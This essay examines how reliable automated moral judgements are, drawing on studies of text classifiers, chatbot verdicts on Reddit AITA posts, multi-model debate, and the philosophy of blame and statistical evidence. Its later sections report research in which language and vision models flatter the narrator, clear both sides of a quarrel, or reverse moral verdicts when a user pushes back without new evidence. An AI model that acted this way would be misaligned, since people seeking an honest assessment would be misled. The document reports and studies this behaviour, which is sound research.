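### Errors that repetition does not remove

Averaging fifty labels cancels random errors, but not errors that depend on how someone writes, what they write about or where they post.

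Suppose Priya enjoys arguing about public policy, and her opponents often begin with "you're wrong because". The classifier wrongly labels 8% of blameless replies as blame on average, but 30% of blameless replies to her. Even if nobody ever blames her, she will collect about 15 negative labels in 50 replies, and about 1,500 in 5,000. The longer record looks more convincing even though the true share of replies that blame her is still zero.

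Yeste and Rosso (2026) measured this kind of error in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*. They tested a classifier that detects which of 19 human values a sentence appeals to, using news articles and party manifestos that experts had labelled. For one value, concern for other people's equality and welfare, it gave a false alarm on 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lacked the value, compared with 2.8% of the news sentences that lacked it. The wording of manifestos apparently causes more false alarms, and a workplace classifier might likewise give more false alarms for one employee's wording than for another's.

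The most accurate remedy they found is to have people label some documents from each group and use those labels to correct the group's figure. About 20 documents per group were enough to improve on plain counts for the clearest differences. To do the same for individuals, a company would need people to read and label a sample of each employee's messages, and those readers would then know a good deal about the employee without the classifier.

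### From a group to one of its members

Botzer and colleagues also compared men with women, using two forums where posters state their age and gender in the title. They report that being male is associated with a 35% increase in receiving a negative judgement on r/relationship_advice. This increase is in the odds, which are the number of negative judgements divided by the number of positive ones, though many readers would take it to mean that men are 35% more likely to receive a negative judgement.

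| r/relationship_advice | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative judgements | 26,281 | 20,714 | |
| Positive judgements | 53,416 | 57,126 | |
| Share that is negative | 33.0% | 26.6% | 6.4 points, or 24% higher |
| Odds of a negative judgement | 0.49 | 0.36 | 36% higher |

The 36% comes from the raw counts, while the reported 35% comes from a model that also accounts for age. Both are legitimate figures for the odds, but the shares are easier to understand. They also show how little we can infer about any one man from the difference. Two-thirds of the judgements of men were positive, so the best guess for a post by a man or a woman is that it was judged positively.

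The difference may not reflect how people judge men. In *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024) found a larger gap on AITA, where men's odds of a negative judgement were 2.21 times women's. To test whether readers were harsher on men or men posted about worse behaviour, the researchers matched stories by men with similar stories by women. Among the pairs that human raters agreed were similar, men did worse by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error from 10 points better to 16 points worse. Most of the original gap seems to come from differences between the stories, though a modest bias is still possible, and men did do worse in stories about friendship and relationships.

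This is compatible with commenters favouring their own gender. Women wrote about four-fifths of the comments that Hou and colleagues analysed, so on a rough calculation men would end up about two points behind, well within that margin. A program that treated being male as a sign of guilt would mostly penalise a man for stories that other men chose to post.

A tool can be accurate about a group but wrong about many of its members. Yeste and Rosso found a way to set the classifier's cut-off that brought the total number of value mentions to within 1% of the experts' count, but its F1 score on single sentences, averaged over the values, was only 0.34 out of 1. False alarms and misses were about equally common, so they cancelled out in the total, but a person whose sentence triggered a false alarm would still be labelled wrongly.

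Totals can also be wrong. The same classifier counted 39% too few mentions with the default cut-off, and 28% too many with the cut-off that gave the best benchmark score. Gemma-2-9B, a small language model, was off by 54% to 86%, depending on how it was used. It also reversed one of the comparisons, with appeals to novelty and excitement appearing more common in news than in manifestos. Larger models may do better, but a researcher would have to test this.

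### Searching for a few wrongdoers

Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 employees harass their colleagues. The company buys a tool that correctly classifies 90% of the harassers and 90% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| All employees | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 people flagged, or about 16%, have harassed anyone. A manager who knows that the tool is "90% accurate" could easily think that each of them is 90% likely to be guilty. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because innocent staff outnumber harassers 49 to 1. For the same reason, a tool that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

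A second check would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. Both checks would flag about 16 harassers and 10 innocent people, so most people flagged twice would be guilty. But if the errors come from how people write, running the tool on next month's messages will flag many of the same innocent people again.

A different tool may not be independent either. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. The teams that used official records on the whole population had widely differing methods, but their five best models all missed the same 21% of the people who went on to have a child, and combining models did not improve the predictions. Of the people the best model predicted would have a child, 55% did. Having a child is easy to define and record,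 and 15% of the population had one in that period. Serious misconduct is usually rarer, and people often disagree about whether it happened.

### From past words to character and future conduct

People usually want a moral score because they think it shows what someone is like or predicts what that person will do next. The evidence on both uses is discouraging, though little of it concerns moral valence tools directly.

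In *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025) gave 114 Reddit users questionnaires about traits such as callous manipulation and enjoyment of cruelty, and analysed nearly 57,000 of their comments. None of the traits significantly predicted how toxic the comments were, although a study with so few people could have missed a weak connection. Users who said they took part in hostile exchanges used more negative and emotional language, but so did users who said they were the targets. A score based on such language could therefore fail to distinguish a bully from the person being bullied.

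As for future conduct, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) attempted 484 predictions in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*. They used over 15,000 pieces of information about American children and their families, covering birth to age nine, to predict outcomes at age fifteen, including whether the child had been suspended or expelled from school and how often they had sold drugs. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the models did no better than guessing the average. The models' median advantage in R² over a model using a single piece of information was 0.01.

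Cantrell and colleagues point out that six years is a long time to predict over, and that a model built for one outcome, with more people or a shorter horizon, might do better. Newer methods might also help. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) present *LifeSentence*, a language model with 24 billion parameters that takes life histories written as text, and suggest that conventional methods do poorly partly because they ignore the order of events. But in the Dutch contest, a language model trained on life histories had an F1 score of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a conventional method.

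Predictions there were better for a smaller group of people who had answered a survey, largely because the survey asked whether they intended to have children. Sivak and colleagues built a simple model from that question alone, and only 38% of the models that teams submitted for the survey data outperformed it.

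## How reliable is a machine's verdict on a particular act?

A single verdict avoids the problems of adding up labels, but it has to be right about one particular act. Suppose Lena writes, "I told my brother's boss that he has been drinking." Whether she did wrong depends partly on the facts, such as whether her brother had been drinking and whether he drives a school bus or designs websites. Her brother might add that she had promised to keep it secret. Her intention matters, because she may have wanted to protect the children on the bus or to get back at him over a loan. She may have an excuse if the boss asked her directly and she panicked. Local custom matters too, since communities differ in how seriously they take telling outsiders about a relative's troubles.

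Her sentence contains none of this. A longer message would probably include more of the facts and her own view of her intentions, but not her brother's account.

### Judgements without context

Talat and colleagues object that Delphi's only context was the text a user typed. Many of its makers' examples describe no particular event or person. "Stealing money if you are bored" could refer to anyone, so a label on it can only apply to a kind of act. Sometimes even the kind of act is unclear. "Stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" could mean using a cheeseburger as the weapon or stabbing a person who has one.

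The argument is weaker against a chatbot, which can read a long account and ask questions, but chatbots often don't ask. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models judge AITA posts and allowed them to answer with a request for more information. Under two of the prompts that demanded a verdict, the models withheld a verdict in 2% of cases or fewer. When the researchers sent the story with no instructions, 21% of the replies gave no verdict.

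A tool can misjudge a local custom even when the text mentions the place. Many people in India regard the left hand as unclean and eat with the right, but Delphi rated eating with the left hand in India as acceptable. The description named the country, so the fault lay in the model and its mostly American training data. Delphi did return "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon, a prohibition that American annotators are more likely to know. A current chatbot would very probably account for the Indian custom, but it could still misjudge the act if the user left out the country or didn't mention that the diner's right arm was in plaster.

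Missing context also weakens the tests that researchers use to measure moral judgement. The most cited is probably ETHICS, which supplied some of Delphi's training data. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), who both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random items from each of three parts of it. They found that 17% of the items on utilitarianism, and 8% of those on duties and rules, needed more context before anyone could answer them correctly. The utilitarianism items involve choosing the more pleasant of two situations, and the philosophers disagreed with 19% of the official answers. They also found that a model could answer 18% of the items on duties just by knowing what is physically impossible. The samples are small and the philosophers' own labels are open to dispute, but a model with a perfect score on the pleasantness items would give answers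 that two philosophers reject about a fifth of the time.

### The same story in different words

A reliable verdict should not depend on details irrelevant to the act. To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another language model rewrite their 2,939 AITA posts in 11 ways. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one preserved the original conflict. The researchers then compared the four models' verdicts on the rewritten posts with their usual verdicts on the originals. In a separate test, they changed only the prompt.

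| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial edit, such as a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| A sentence that makes the narrator look better or worse | 10.8% |
| The same story in neutral language, in the first or third person | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict, instead of after it | 22.8% |
| The same instructions, moved to the field for standing instructions | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all | 55.0% |

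Some of this is random variation. When a model judged the same original post three times, it gave inconsistent verdicts on between 3.9% of posts (GPT-4.1) and 13.4% (DeepSeek V3). van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the trivial edits had little effect beyond this noise. That is less clear for GPT-4.1, which changed 7.3% of its verdicts after a trivial edit.

The change of viewpoint matters more in practice. Someone confiding in a chatbot writes "I", whereas a manager's incident report describes the same events in the third person, and third-person versions changed 27.3% of verdicts. Lena's conduct is the same whoever describes it, although part of the effect may have a good explanation. The rewriting removed the forum's slang, the researchers adapted the prompt to match, and they acknowledge that retelling a story can subtly alter how deliberate an act seems.

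The added sentences had some odd effects. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink tea, because caffeine often made her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, self-justifications like this raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted raised it by 4.3 points, which is easier to defend, since other people's reactions are some evidence of fault.

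The figures for the prompts need more caution because the researchers chose this sample so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of all verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable, so typical posts would probably show smaller changes. The 55% also includes replies that gave no verdict and some errors in sorting free-form advice into categories. Still, with the basic prompt, 38.2% of verdicts in this sample put the fault on the narrator alone, compared with 9.2% when the models received only the story. Someone who tells a chatbot what happened is much less likely to be told that they alone were to blame than someone who asks for a ruling.

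Verdicts were least stable in unclear cases. Across the rewritten stories, verdicts against the other party changed 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that nobody was at fault changed far more often (the paper gives both 30.2% and 54.0%). Four models that work through a problem before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. Their verdicts agreed least across prompts in the cases where they rechecked their reasoning most, probably because hard cases prompt more rechecking.

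### The same act in different circumstances

A verdict should change when a relevant fact changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether this happens in 22 models, using 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They varied the dilemmas by spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the reader's family. They gave each version to each model 60 times, varying the question's wording and the order of the options so that their effects would largely cancel out.

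Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. This is not necessarily a fault, because people changed their answers too. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the family versions changed answers most, by 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3). For most of the models, explicit benefits had the largest effect. GPT-4o mini gave the same kind of answer as people on 65% of the original dilemmas, but the sizes of its shifts correlated only loosely with theirs (0.28 to 0.50).

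A model that agrees with people about a bare description may disagree with them once someone adds a detail. The person describing the act can also influence the verdict by choosing which true details to include. For example, Lena is more likely to get a favorable verdict if she mentions the children on the bus.

### Asking more than one model

People might consult several models in the hope of a safer verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tried this by pairing GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash with one another. They used the 1,000 posts that had divided commenters most, out of 3,272 from early 2025. When two models disagreed, each read the other's verdict and reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds.

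When two models answered at the same time, they agreed in the first round on 53% to 66% of the posts. GPT-4.1 found the poster not at fault in about four-fifths of cases. Gemini did so in about half, and blamed the poster alone in about a third. The verdict on many posts therefore depended on which model gave it. In the debates that followed, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on at most 3.1% of posts, while the other two models changed theirs on 28% to 41%.

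When the models took turns, the order mattered. If Claude answered first, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately on nearly 90% of posts, but if GPT-4.1 answered first, Claude agreed immediately on only about 40%. GPT-4.1 rarely changed an answer it had already given, but it usually matched one it had just been shown. Such agreement is weak evidence, because the second answer is not independent of the first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, and they describe the models as outdated, so current models may well behave differently.

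### Judging pictures

Some models judge images as well as text. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) showed 13 of them pictures and asked whether the behaviour in each was morally wrong. A simulated user then disagreed with the answer without offering new evidence. On average, models with freely downloadable weights reversed their answers on 33.5% of real photographs and 42.9% of artificial images, while commercial models did so on 7.3% and 16.4%. GPT-4o reversed its answer on only 2.5% of the photographs.

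Not every reversal came from giving in to the user. One small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, called about half of the photographs morally wrong at first and 99.9% of them wrong after the objection, which looks more like a breakdown than persuasion. On the artificial images, the objection often improved accuracy, but most models still scored below 50% on a question with two possible answers.

In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user disagreed with the models' judgements for up to five rounds, and the 23 open models changed about 58% to 60% of them. The researchers also pasted a small tick or cross onto the picture. The mark gave no evidence about what the people in the picture did, but it changed about 12% to 13% of the judgements. The researchers had switched off the random element in the models' answers, so chance variation does not explain these changes.

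### Taking the narrator's side

Lena's brother would tell the story differently, and a chatbot might agree with him as readily as with her. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that, on average, models approved of the poster's actions in 51% of the AITA cases where the human consensus was against the poster.

Klem and Peters (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They took 1,000 conflicts in which AITA had cleared the poster, and paired each post with a retelling from the other party's point of view. In May 2026, they asked four chatbots whether each narrator was at fault, using both the public websites and the interfaces that developers use. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which a chatbot cleared both narrators.

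| Model | Public website | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Klem and Peters count every double acquittal as flattery, which probably overstates how often the chatbots flatter. The chatbots could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", with no option for "nobody did wrong", which would sometimes have been a consistent reason for clearing both people. Each narrator may also leave out whatever looks bad, so a judge who believed both accounts might clear both without trying to please either. And the tea drinker's boyfriend got a harsher verdict when he defended himself, so models do not simply agree with whatever a narrator asserts. However, the cause makes little difference to the two people in a quarrel, because each can still get a favourable ruling that takes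 no account of what the other would have said.

The gap between the two columns also affects how much readers can trust other research. According to a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96% of 113 studies of flattery relied mainly on developer interfaces, which most of the public never uses.

### Where people disagree

These experiments often treat the human verdict as the standard, but people disagree about many cases. AITA gives a post the same label whether 55% or 95% of its readers agree. A tool that predicted the majority's label would count as correct in both cases, even though it contradicted nearly half of the readers in the first.

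Chen and colleagues collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 AITA dilemmas and measured how the readers divided and how certain they sounded. In 105 of the dilemmas, the smaller side had between 30% and 50% of the verdicts. This shows that hundreds of people can read the same story and remain sharply divided, but because the researchers deliberately chose many divided cases, it does not show how often AITA's readers disagree in general. The majority usually sounded more certain when the minority was small, but in close cases the minority sometimes did, so confidence did not reliably indicate the majority's verdict.

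A label alone doesn't show how divided readers were. Suppose they split 52 to 48 over a case like Lena's. If she learned only that she was "at fault", she might apologise to her brother for something that almost half of them would have defended. If she also knew about the split, she might conclude that reasonable people disagree about loyalty and safety.

### People are inconsistent too

Holding machines to a standard that people do not meet would be unfair. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants made six of the choices repeatedly, in several sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when the considerations were evenly balanced. In Chen and colleagues'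 control group, 5.3% of AITA judgements changed or weakened within minutes.

These figures are not far from the 3.9% to 13.4% of posts on which van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models gave a different verdict when run again. The comparison is rough, because the kidney choices had two options and were repeated days apart, while the models chose among five verdicts on everyday quarrels. But it gives no reason to think that people are more consistent than machines when they judge the same case twice.

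People also respond to pressure. When Chen and colleagues told participants how other readers had voted, those in the minority changed their verdict or lost confidence 27.3% of the time. That is more often than the commercial image models reversed their verdicts on average, although the participants had learned something about other people's opinions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not ask people to judge the rewritten stories, so there is no human comparison for the larger effects of viewpoint and prompt.

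Better models will probably remove some of these faults. Models can learn more customs, and developers can make them less sensitive to a tick on a photograph or the position of an instruction. Rabby and colleagues found that a model reversed its verdicts on photographs less often when told to reason step by step from what it could see. In the best case, reversals fell from 27% to under 1%.

Flattery may take more work to reduce. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it at each stage of training in three families of small open models. It had reached at least 85% of its final level on every test by the end of the stage in which models learn from example conversations. Many researchers had blamed a later stage, in which models learn from people's preferences between answers. Developers may therefore have to change the example conversations as well. Reducing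 flattery can also make a model too critical, a trade-off that *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports for its own training method. That paper does not claim to have established what the best reply would be.

Improving the model will not recover facts that the text leaves out. A better chatbot might prompt Lena to say what her brother does for a living, which would help if she answered honestly. It still would not have his account unless he joined the conversation. A classifier that scans staff messages cannot prompt anyone for more details. A human adviser who read only Lena's message would lack the same facts, but a friend of the family could telephone the brother before taking sides.

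Better models also won't settle cases in which informed people disagree about what matters most. Developers could make a model return the same verdict on Lena every time, whatever the wording. But if readers who knew all the facts still split 52 to 48, she couldn't tell from that consistency which side was right.

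## What would still be wrong with a tool that was always accurate?

Developers might one day correct most of the errors described so far. Talat and colleagues think that would not be enough, and argue that any language model that judges the morality of situations should count as "unsafe at any accuracy". One way to test this is to imagine a tool that always gives the label careful human judges would give if they knew all the facts. (The judges could still be mistaken, because agreement does not make an act wrong.)

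Suppose Owen, a senior analyst at a consulting firm, tells a client that a report is late because his junior colleague Farida missed her deadline. In fact, Farida sent him her draft on time, and he left it unopened for nine days. The firm's tool has the emails and a transcript of the meeting, and it labels Owen's remark "wrong", as careful judges would.

The firm could let the software send Owen a reprimand and cut his bonus without anyone looking at the case. It could have his manager, Ruth, sign whatever reprimands the software drafts. Or Ruth could take the label as a reason to read the emails and talk to Owen and Farida before making up her own mind.

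The objections about blame and accountability apply mainly to the fully automatic reprimand. The objections about understanding and the right to reply also apply if Ruth only signs it. The objection about statistical evidence depends on what the label is based on, regardless of who makes the decision.

### Blame as an exchange

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) asked whether blame would still make sense if earlier causes determined everything people do. His answer starts from resentment. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way I would not resent the accident. Resentment reflects a demand that other people show us some goodwill. Indignation reflects the same demand on behalf of others, and we feel guilt when we fail to meet it ourselves.

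An excuse such as "he didn't know" is part of this exchange. It leaves the demand in place and shows that the person did not flout it. A plea such as "he's only a child" instead invites us to stop making the demand, at least in full. We then tend towards what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. He writes that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

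*Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall, 2007) uses a similar example to explain what a demand is. If someone is standing on your foot, you could show him that you are in pain, perhaps just by grimacing, and hope that he cares. Or you could demand that he move, which claims authority over him and makes him answerable to you. Many requirements don't give other people this authority. Reason requires us not to contradict ourselves, for example, but a stranger normally has no standing to demand that we comply. Moral obligations, in Darwall's view, are what members of the moral community may demand of one another. *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (Korsgaard, 2007) lists Darwall's conditions for addressing such a demand: both parties have authority, the person addressed is competent to respond, and accountability results.

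Neither Strawson nor Darwall is discussing software, but their accounts suggest an argument about it:

1. To blame someone is to address a moral demand to them, which they can answer.
2. Only someone who is open to such demands in return can address one.
3. A program is not open to moral demands.
4. So a program cannot blame Owen, even if he deserves blame.

On this view, the automatic reprimand is worded as blame but works more like a spell-checker underlining a mistake. Cutting Owen's bonus may improve his behaviour, and that may be all the firm wants. But then the firm is managing him, which is what Strawson means by the objective attitude, even though nothing about Owen gives it a reason to stop treating him as a responsible adult.

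Philosophers also say that a person can lack the standing to blame someone, even when that someone deserves blame. Yaure discusses three widely accepted conditions for standing in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter*. The wrong must be the blamer's business, and the blamer must be neither hypocritical nor complicit in the wrong. Hypocrisy is the standard case, although Fritz and Miller (2021) note that philosophers disagree about why hypocrites lack standing. One account is that hypocrites implicitly reject the moral equality of persons by holding others to rules from which they exempt themselves.

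A program is not a hypocrite, since it has never blamed a junior colleague for its own delay, as Ruth may well have done. This suggests that a program lacks something more basic than standing in the usual sense, because it was never in a position to complain. A hypocrite, by contrast, belongs to the moral community and has lost only the right to make a particular complaint.

Complicity is more of a problem. If the firm gave Owen so much work that he could not keep up with his inbox, it is partly to blame for the delay, and sending its complaint through software does not change that. Yaure argues that the three conditions are stand-ins for something harder to observe, and that challenging them helps people reach a shared understanding of the wrong. When Owen asks Ruth "who are you to say that?", he may be starting a useful conversation about what the firm expects of its analysts. He would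 learn much less by replying to an automatic email with the same question.

The third premise is open to dispute. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that blaming AI systems can make sense because it can serve many of the functions that blaming people serves. Strawson would probably reply that an account of blame based only on its usefulness leaves out something vital. But even if Altehenger and Menges are right, it does not follow that a program can blame anyone, because it could be a sensible target of blame without being able to make demands of its own.

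The best reply to the whole argument is that the tool need not do the blaming. A smoke alarm is useful even though it only detects smoke and leaves people to decide whether anyone is at fault. Similarly, Ruth can learn from the label that something happened and then blame Owen herself. A reprimand is also not objectionable merely because it arrives through a machine. A printed letter, like the tool, is not a member of the moral community, but an employer can blame an employee by letter because someone sent it and can answer for it.

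So this argument rules out a reprimand that no person sends. It has less force against Ruth when she signs one without looking, since she is a person with some authority over Owen. But if he tells her he never saw Farida's email, she has no idea whether to accept the excuse, so she is not equipped to continue the exchange she started.

### Who answers for the verdict?

Talat and colleagues base their argument about accountability on Delphi, but it applies to any tool trained on many people's judgements. They write that "we hold agents accountable for their deeds, not machines for their operations". Each annotator could answer for the judgements they gave, but annotators have no control over how a model uses them and usually do not know. The model combines the judgements into new verdicts that no individual has made, so nobody is clearly accountable for those verdicts. Talat and colleagues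 conclude that moral judgements are dangerous without some way to hold an agent to account.

The annotators have never heard of Owen. The developers sold a general product and did not choose to use it on bonuses. The firm's directors bought it because of its record, and Ruth did not know that the tool had sent anything. Each has a fairly good reason to refer Owen to somebody else, and the accuracy of the verdict does not help him find out whom to ask.

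The obvious remedy is to make someone answerable for the tool's output. Ruth could answer for reprimands the way an editor answers for newspaper articles written by others. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain what this would involve in *The Testimony Gap*. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons. They argue that machines cannot assert anything because they cannot be responsible for what they do, so a machine's output becomes a reason for belief only when a person vouches for it.

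Brandom gives the example of a parrot that reliably squawks "that is red" in front of red things. We can learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, much as we can learn the temperature from a thermometer. But the parrot has not made a claim and could not defend one. If Ruth relies on the tool's label, she is the one who claims that Owen did wrong. If he disputes this, pointing to the label might excuse her mistake, but it would not justify the charge.

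Sparrow and Flenady do not require Ruth to know how the tool works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it over time and found it reliable. Accuracy helps answer this objection more than Talat and colleagues suggest, because an always accurate tool would give Ruth good grounds to vouch for it. Having a person who accepts that responsibility and can reverse a verdict largely answers the objection.

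But the firm could make her responsible in name only. If she has to sign 200 reprimands a day and may not overrule the software, she will take the blame for decisions she did not really make. The researcher Madeleine Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb a crash. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains the term as excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator. Sparrow and Flenady also think it can be unjust to hold people responsible for a machine's claims that they could not have checked.

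People may also blame the software instead of its owners, though the evidence is mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes an experiment in which participants read about publicised AI failures. When the story involved a moral violation, they judged the AI's conduct to be more wrong, but not that of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that participants who blamed an AI system for harm also blamed its developers more. The findings are compatible, because some people may blame everyone more than others do. Neither study shows that anyone could answer Owen's questions.

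### This act, or cases like it

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) describes a case in which a taxi weaving across the road forces Mrs Smith to swerve and crash. She could not see the taxi's colour, but six in ten taxis in town that night belonged to the company Red Cab. A civil court normally requires only that a claim be more probable than not, and it is 60% probable that Red Cab's taxi caused the crash. Yet most people are reluctant to make the company pay.

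Raising the probability does not remove the reluctance. In Thomson's second case, two men independently shoot at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets and the other man fires five. A single pellet kills the victim, and nobody can tell whose it was, so the probability that it was Tice's is 95%. Over two-thirds of the judges in a survey Thomson cites translated "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability of 95% or less, but she expects readers to feel uneasy about convicting Tice of murder.

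Thomson suggests that people want evidence with the right causal connection to what the defendant did. Testimony that the taxi looked red would have this connection, because the taxi's being red would explain what the witness saw. Evidence of a drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also have it, because the party would help explain the crash. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis explains neither the crash nor what the witness saw. Thomson accepts that statistics can sometimes have the right connection. If a firm's workforce differs greatly in racial composition from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the figures and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant, so the figures can be evidence in that applicant's case.

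Thomson admits it is hard to say why this connection matters, since eyewitnesses may be less reliable than statistics. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she answers that individualised evidence gives a kind of guarantee that a correct verdict is not correct by luck.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, describe the difference using a condition they call Sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if you most probably would not have held it had it been false. Suppose you believe that your lottery ticket has lost because the odds of winning were a million to one. You would believe this even if you had won. If you believe it because you checked the numbers in the newspaper, you would probably have believed otherwise had you won, even if your chance of error is still one in a million.

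These examples suggest that a verdict on someone should rest on evidence connected to what that person did. Resemblance to past wrongdoers lacks this connection, so it is not enough for a verdict, even if it makes guilt very probable.

Whether this rules out the firm's tool depends on what information the tool uses. It might use the email log. If Farida had sent her draft late, the log would have been different and so would the label, so the log is evidence about Owen's own act. Or the tool might use only Owen's seniority, workload and department, because people with his profile who blame a junior colleague have always turned out to be in the wrong. In that case, the label would have been the same even if Owen had been the first exception.

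"Always accurate" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that the tool has never yet been wrong, but such a tool may still rely on profiles, and the objection applies to it in full. If it means that the tool would have given the right answer whatever Owen had done, then the tool must be responding to what he did, and most of this objection no longer applies.

The usual reply is that human judges generalise too. Lewis Ross points out that one could estimate the chance that an eyewitness is mistaken by comparing her with similar witnesses. Enoch and colleagues make the same point about a witness who is 70% reliable at recognising a company's buses. About 30 in every 100 buses she identifies as the company's will belong to someone else.

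This is a good answer to anyone who objects to the tool only because it learned from past cases. A doctor also learns to read X-rays from other people's X-rays, but her diagnosis still depends on the patient's own. Past cases can teach a judge how much weight to give a piece of evidence. Using them in place of evidence about Owen is harder to defend, whether it is done by the tool or by an experienced manager who "knows the type".

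Scholars also disagree about how much any of this should matter. Enoch and Fisher write in *Sense and "Sensitivity"* that courts often refuse statistical evidence even when it supports a conclusion just as strongly as evidence they accept. But Enoch and colleagues do not think the law should value Sensitivity for its own sake. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper from the same group, criticises such thinking as "knowledge-fetishism". The group instead defends the courts by pointing to incentives. If Owen would lose his bonus because of his profile however he treated Farida, the penalty would give him no reason to treat her fairly.

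The philosopher Rima Basu argues more radically in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can itself wrong someone, and that people care about what others believe of them as well as how others treat them. If a waiter expects a Black diner to tip badly because of statistics about race, he wrongs the diner, even if the statistics are correct and the diner does tip badly. If Basu is right, Ruth could wrong Owen by believing him guilty on the basis of his profile, even though he is guilty and she has not yet acted on that belief.

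Many philosophers disagree, partly because we cannot choose our beliefs at will. They would say that the wrong lies in what the believer goes on to do. Ruth might also ask what else she should believe if the evidence is overwhelming. The dispute matters little for the reprimand, which is an act and not just a belief. But Basu's objection applies most clearly to the people who read the tool's labels, so keeping a human in charge does not answer it.

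### Taking a verdict on trust

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why. Someone who understands can explain the reasons in her own words and judge similar cases whose details differ. Hills thinks that acting well requires doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. A correct verdict alone does not provide a grasp of those reasons, so a person who simply trusts it falls short of acting well.

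Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a similar tool. Adam's father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, he will probably live another decade with a reduced quality of life. Otherwise, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts, "with astounding accuracy", what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps easily that night.

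Sparrow expects readers to find Adam shallow, unlike a man who uses an app to calculate compound interest or one who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Anyone competent could solve those two men's problems for them, but a moral problem belongs to the person who faces it, and any remorse will be for that person's own decision. Sparrow also thinks that good moral advice gets part of its weight from the life of the person who gives it, so a sentence that is profound when a wise person says it can be banal on a tea towel.

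The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because Adam sleeps so easily. If he had used the app's advice to find considerations he had missed, and then thought hard about them, he would look much less foolish. Sparrow himself accepts that asking for advice can show that someone is taking a decision seriously, and that anyone can offer a useful way to frame a problem.

If Ruth has only the label, she knows that Owen's remark was wrong but not whether the fault was misleading the client, exposing Farida to unfair criticism, or naming a colleague to a client at all. These faults would call for different responses. If naming colleagues is the problem, Owen should stop doing it even when they really are late. If the problem is that he blamed Farida for his own delay, he should correct the record with the client, and he may still truthfully report a colleague's delay next month. A manager who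 doesn't understand why a remark was wrong is likely to handle the next case badly unless she consults the tool again.

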